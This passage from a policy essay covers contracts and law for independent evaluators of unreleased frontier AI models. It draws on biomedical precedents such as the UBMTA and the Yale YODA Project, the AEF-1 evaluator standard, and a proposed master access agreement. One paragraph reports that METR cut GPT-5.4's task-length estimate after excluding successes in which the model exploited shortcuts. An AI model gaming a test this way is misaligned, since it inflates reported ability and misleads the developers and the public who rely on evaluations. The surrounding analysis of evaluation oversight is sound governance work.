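Dario Amodei wants Congress to turn some of these promises into law. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself without people, and control over the overall pace of development. He had already committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with employee-like access in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. A legal duty to admit such evaluators would address the weakness in METR's current position, which is that Anthropic can decide to stop admitting them.

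Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published earlier in the year, would require developers of the most capable models to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. The policy also includes whistleblower protections.

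The ban on financial ties would need careful drafting, because a fee that a developer pays an evaluator is itself a financial tie. METR's free use of models from the companies it assesses might be another. The assignment system seems more useful than the ban, because an evaluator has less reason to please a company that can't choose the evaluator's replacement.

Critics have mostly attacked Amodei's standing to propose rules. Karpf (2026) responded to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* by asking whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Terry (2026) reports an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again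 Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a small one. But it applies less to the provisions on outside evaluation than to those on pace. A limit on pace could preserve Anthropic's lead, whereas an evaluator whom Anthropic can't choose or dismiss mainly burdens Anthropic. Lawmakers could also exempt small developers, as California did for many of SB 53's duties.

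A federal law could leave evaluators and readers worse off if it replaced stronger state laws. Anthropic's published position is that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strict. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges a leaked draft of an Anthropic bill not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. SB 53, for example, requires developers to describe and justify their redactions. If a federal law displaced it without including a similar rule, readers would lose one of the few protections that doesn't depend on a contract.

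## Standard agreements and independent intermediaries

Most evaluators of unreleased models still depend on a contract, which they usually negotiate alone. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that developers typically grant access to non-public information through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Biomedicine has tried two alternatives, standard agreements and independent intermediaries. A standard agreement would save a small evaluator from negotiating each clause again. An intermediary, such as a university that decides who gets access, would take some decisions away from the company.

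### How 532 institutions came to share a contract

*Use and Misuse of Material Transfer Agreements* (Bubela, Guebert and Mishra, 2015) reports that by early 2015, 532 institutions, most of them American, had signed the master text of the Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement (UBMTA) and could exchange materials with a short letter. If each pair had negotiated its own contract, they would have needed about 141,000 contracts.

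The system can be very quick. In the National Research Council's *Finding the Path* (1999), the head of MIT's licensing office said that if both universities had agreed to use the standard form, "we will accept the signature of the professor".

Signatories use the UBMTA less than their number suggests, because they can propose other terms for any transfer. Walsh and colleagues' survey found many agreements with reach-through claims or limits on publication, which the UBMTA does not impose. Some of those agreements were with companies, which the UBMTA was not written for.

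Small changes to a standard agreement can also undo its benefit. The University of California sends out materials under a modified Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement, so the recipient's office has to review and sign each one, which Bubela and colleagues think defeats the purpose of a standard agreement. Addgene, a non-profit that distributes plasmids (small rings of DNA), uses the same agreement for every depositor, and recipients must sign it online without changes. The Structural Genomics Consortium, which supplies chemical probes for drug research, uses an agreement with only four clauses.

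### Why universities keep negotiating

University contract offices are expected both to earn money from the institution's research and to help scientists share it, and these jobs conflict. The offices also have reason to be cautious, because an officer is more likely to be blamed for accepting a bad clause than for a lab mouse arriving two months late. Nielsen, Bubela and colleagues (2018), in *Provenance and risk in transfer of biological materials*, argue that risk aversion dominates transfer negotiations, which are often convoluted even when the transfer is straightforward.

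The legal risk seems small. Bubela and colleagues searched American, British and European databases for lawsuits that mentioned a material transfer agreement and found 24. Of the 23 they classified, only four were over an alleged breach of the agreement. In 18, the agreement was evidence in a larger dispute. They think the most likely explanation is that universities lack the staff to enforce their agreements and that most of the materials aren't worth a lawsuit.

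A search of court records misses disputes that end with a lawyer's letter. The companies in the Synthroid and deferiprone cases kept researchers quiet for long periods mainly through warnings, so a clause can do harm even if nobody litigates it. But those cases involved clinical-trial contracts, with far more money at stake than in a typical exchange of lab mice.

Walsh and colleagues found that negotiation can take more than a month even when nobody sues. But a standard contract can't remove every obstacle. Bubela and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists make only about 35% of mouse strains available to others, partly because they fear a rival will publish first and partly because shipping mice takes time and money.

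They mainly recommend making the contract proportionate to the risk. A simple agreement is enough for most early-stage research, and lawyers should save their time for materials that are dangerous or commercially valuable. The Jackson Laboratory already works roughly this way. It sends mice to academics with a simple notice that the mice are for research and not for sale, but it may release a strain to a company only after the company signs an agreement with the institution that deposited it.

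Bubela and colleagues recommend detailed contracts for transfers to industry and for materials on their way to clinical or commercial use. In one case, St. Jude Children's Research Hospital sent the University of Pennsylvania an engineered receptor used to direct immune cells against cancer. The research moved from the laboratory to patients, but the contract's definition of a modified derivative stayed the same, and the two institutions went to court. A better contract would have specified which changes required a new negotiation.

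By these criteria, an unreleased AI model is a hard case because it is valuable and usually intended for commercial release, so a one-page letter would not be enough. But some clauses need to vary more between tests than others. An evaluator that holds a version without safeguards needs much stricter security than one that queries an ordinary version, but both can have the same right to publish a bad score. The parties could therefore fix the publication clause in a master text and use the letter to set the scope and security for each test.

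### Whether standard terms help the weaker side

Standard wording protects the weaker party only if the stronger party doesn't write it alone. The tag on a bag of genetically modified corn was a standard agreement, and it banned research by everyone who bought the seed. The UBMTA came from NIH, and the universities that sign it both send and receive materials. A university that insisted on harsh terms as a provider would face them as a recipient. An AI evaluator never supplies the developer with a model, so the developer has no such reason to accept mild terms.

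A master agreement would also save AI companies less time than it saved universities. With six developers and ten evaluators, it would replace at most 60 separate contracts with 16 signatures. That saving would be convenient, but it isn't a strong reason for a developer to give up control.

The better argument for a standard is that it limits how far evaluators compete by accepting worse terms. If one evaluator refuses an approval clause, the developer can look for one that will accept it. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardised terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. If every evaluator used the same publication clause, a developer that rejected it would have to do without them. Evaluators would need legal advice before agreeing on such a clause, because antitrust law can forbid competitors from jointly refusing to deal. A standard written or required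 by a government would avoid much of that problem.

A standard could also hold back evaluators that can negotiate better terms. In the autumn of 2026, METR's published terms with Anthropic changed from an approval clause to a redaction clause within weeks. A standard based on common practice in 2025 might have included OpenAI's approval clause, and Anthropic could have cited it as normal practice. A standard should therefore set minimum terms and let evaluators negotiate better ones.

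### What Johnson & Johnson handed to Yale

The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project has given outside researchers access to companies' clinical-trial data since 2013. Johnson & Johnson supplies data from its trials of drugs, medical devices and consumer products, and Yale decides who may use them. In Clinical Research News' *Johnson & Johnson Invests More Data In YODA Project* (2017), Joseph Ross of the project said that the company "transfers full authority to us", and Joanne Waldstreicher, Johnson & Johnson's chief medical officer, said that it had given an outside body "full decision rights on access".

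An applicant submits a research proposal, discloses conflicts of interest and watches a training video on the data use agreement, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022). The applicant's institution must be able to sign that agreement on behalf of its staff. The Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* explains that employees of the company that supplied the data can't apply and must use the company's internal process. The data are free. How researchers receive them depends on the company, and one method is a password-protected platform where they can read the data but not change them.

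The project tries to publish every request and its response. Publishing them matters almost as much as who decides on the requests, because a company that answers privately can reject its critics without anyone noticing.

The arrangement has limits as a model for AI. Johnson & Johnson chose to take part, and no evaluator can make a developer do the same. Much of the published description comes from people involved. Waldstreicher, for example, co-wrote the five-year review, *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross and colleagues, 2018). The project avoids specialised requests, which it considers too cumbersome, and can only put such applicants in touch with the company. AI evaluators often need specialised access, such as a version of the model without safeguards or a higher cap on queries.

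Yale's approach therefore suits records of finished tests better than tests of a live model. If a university held an evaluation's transcripts, the developer could still define which secrets applicants must protect, but it couldn't refuse a likely critic access. Johnson & Johnson accepted that loss of control over data about its own products, which can be as commercially awkward as the results of a failed safety test.

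An intermediary can also keep an evaluator's test prompts secret from the developer. AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 after leading policy research at OpenAI, has taken part in a pilot with Google. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), three Google DeepMind researchers wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". If this works outside a pilot, evaluators wouldn't have to rely only on the developer's contractual promise not to read or train on their prompts.

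### The evaluators' own standard

In 2025, members of the AI Evaluator Forum wrote AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent tests. The forum's founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio, AVERI and RAND. The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises what AEF-1 requires. Evaluators need at least open-ended query access to the model, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and autonomy over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. The Hugging Face investigation would have failed the query-access requirement, because its investigators couldn't query the main model.

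SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, has published a detailed account of how it applies AEF-1. It asks for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, as well as one close to the planned release. If SecureBio thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report. It sometimes charges companies for the cost of a test, but never accepts payment that depends on the result.

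SecureBio controls the analysis, interpretation and wording of its public reports. Developers see a draft and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio also removes hazardous biological details, which it identifies using an existing list of material that models should refuse to provide, or by consulting academics, civil society and governments. If it redacts anything, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

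The agreements are weakest on who decides what counts as confidential business information. OpenAI's contract wording covers every output of an unreleased model, so a developer could use it to claim that a bad score is confidential. SecureBio's ban on hiding unfavourable findings would then conflict with the developer's right to protect secrets. SecureBio withholds only hazardous information and protected intellectual property, and this narrower wording would be better for a contract.

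These are also SecureBio's rules for itself, and they bind a developer only if its contract includes them. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but its agreement with OpenAI isn't public. METR helped found the forum but needed OpenAI's approval to publish its own report on the same model in June 2026. An approval right is hard to reconcile with control over how results are presented, so METR either could not get the standard's terms or decided that the access was worth an exception.

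Adan and colleagues are also concerned that organisations which already had the necessary resources did most of the drafting of standards such as AEF-1. Their paper examines joint tests by government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but the institutes leading the exercise ran the models. The public reports don't mention any right for Kenya to rerun the tests or reuse the tools it helped build. Kenya may have had such a right that the reports left out, but the example shows why evaluators must be able to repeat a test to be independent. A standard agreement could help smaller evaluators by requiring the developer to supply the computing power.

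### What the other guidance asks for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the large developers' view. It describes assessors' independent judgement as valuable, but recommends giving them "only the minimum information necessary", and only after they have proved that they can keep it confidential. Its recommendations don't include a right to publish. This approach protects developers from leaks, but also lets them decide how much an assessor needs to know.

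The report distinguishes between kinds of work that call for different contracts. Some assessors check a developer's tests or try to refute its conclusions with different methods. Others supply expertise that the developer lacks and will use internally. A biologist who helps a company design a test could reasonably accept an approval clause, like any other contractor. But if the company publicly cites the work as independent confirmation, the approval clause makes that claim misleading.

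In its May 2026 guidance on testing and reporting, OpenAI asks evaluators to describe the system, the computing budget, their methods and their checks for misleading scores, subject to security and confidentiality. These requests are useful. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but lowered the figure to about 6 after excluding successes in which the model had exploited shortcuts. Reporting only the first number would have overstated the model's ability, which would not have served OpenAI or the public.

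The guidance puts nearly all these duties on evaluators and contains no promise about publication or redaction. OpenAI's own contracts could also make some of what it wants evaluators to report confidential. The guidance's recommended disclosures also omit conflicts of interest, such as free use of the developer's models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), includes them in its minimum disclosures.

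Brundage and colleagues ask more of developers and propose four "assurance levels", which describe how much confidence an audit justifies, whereas the access levels in Charnock and colleagues' paper describe what an evaluator receives. At the lowest level, which they consider the most advanced practice in early 2026, auditors rely heavily on the company's information and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors use more non-public information and assess the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels were not yet feasible.

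The companies would get a structured chance to correct factual errors, but no undue influence over the conclusions. Boards would receive the full report, and outsiders would receive a summary or redacted version. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. AVERI, which led the paper, doesn't plan to perform audits itself, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. The proposal would allow a public summary with very little information, so an access agreement would still need its own publication clause.

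### A short standard agreement

The table sets out a possible master text in plain words. Each term has a precedent, though some precedents come from other fields or cover only part of the term.

| Clause | What the agreement would say | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The evaluator protects trade secrets, security details, personal data and dangerous instructions. Test results are not confidential in themselves. | The University of Texas System's advice to keep results out of the definition |
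| Review | The developer sees the report seven days before publication and may comment. The review ends at launch if that is sooner. | The week's notice in METR's four-company pilot |
| Redaction | The developer may remove confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable. The evaluator may disclose that something is missing and whether it mattered. | SecureBio's practices; METR's terms with Anthropic |
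| Disputes | A person whom both sides chose before the test decides within two days. | Yale's authority over Johnson & Johnson's data |
| Access | The developer provides what the letter lists. If this proves seriously incomplete, it provides more or the evaluator reports the gap. | OpenAI's extra data for the Hugging Face investigators |
| Liability | The developer pays for harm the model does to outsiders if the evaluator followed the safety conditions. Otherwise the evaluator pays its share, up to a cap, except for deliberate misconduct. | Sponsors' cover for injuries in clinical trials |
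| Retaliation | The developer will not sue or cut off access because of a report that went through review. | The EU Code's promise for models already on the market |
| Reuse | The evaluator owns its tests and analysis. The developer does not train on the tests. Other researchers may apply to an independent body to check the transcripts. | The UBMTA; the EU Code; the Yale project |
| Ending | Except in an emergency, the evaluator has 60 days to finish the listed tests. Its right to publish survives. | The UBMTA's extra year |
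| Openness | Either side may publish the agreement. Nothing in it prevents a report to the authorities. | OpenAI's consent to a description of the Hugging Face terms; the SEC's rule on whistleblowers |

The letter for each test would contain the details that vary. A letter for a cybersecurity test might read: "The developer will provide the final checkpoint, with and without safeguards, from 1 to 28 March 2027. The evaluator may read the model's reasoning and use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and will run the tests offline. A named employee of the developer will answer questions within one working day." The token limit matters because, in a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%.

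Charnock and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to anticipate every form of access an evaluator will need. The letter should therefore list the changes that reopen its terms, such as a new checkpoint or a move from offline tests to the internet. It should also cover the evaluator's notes. The developer may reasonably want the notes kept on its premises, but too much control over them could undermine the assessment. A neutral third party could hold a copy for the evaluator to consult while drafting.

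The dispute clause would matter most shortly before a launch. For example, suppose an evaluator sends its draft to the developer on 15 March, ten days before launch. On 20 March the developer asks it to remove the training compute figure and the model's score without safeguards. The evaluator agrees to remove the compute figure but contests removing the score. By 22 March the arbiter rules that the score is a finding, not a trade secret, and the evaluator can publish that day. The arbiter would have to sign a confidentiality agreement and understand the subject, and few people with that expertise have no ties to either side.

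Developers have already accepted parts of this text. Anthropic let METR disclose that it had redacted evidence, and companies that signed the EU Code's safety chapter promised not to store or analyse evaluators' test inputs without permission. Developers would probably most resist the terms that exclude results from confidential information and that make the developer pay for harm to outsiders. No developer has publicly accepted either one in an access agreement.

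A new Illinois law may encourage agreement on a common contract. MINT Lab reports that, from 1 January 2028, the law will require developers that build the most capable models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. These audits are narrower than tests of what a model can do, but their contracts will need many of the same clauses. If the developers write the first widely used audit contract themselves, evaluators may spend years trying to amend it.
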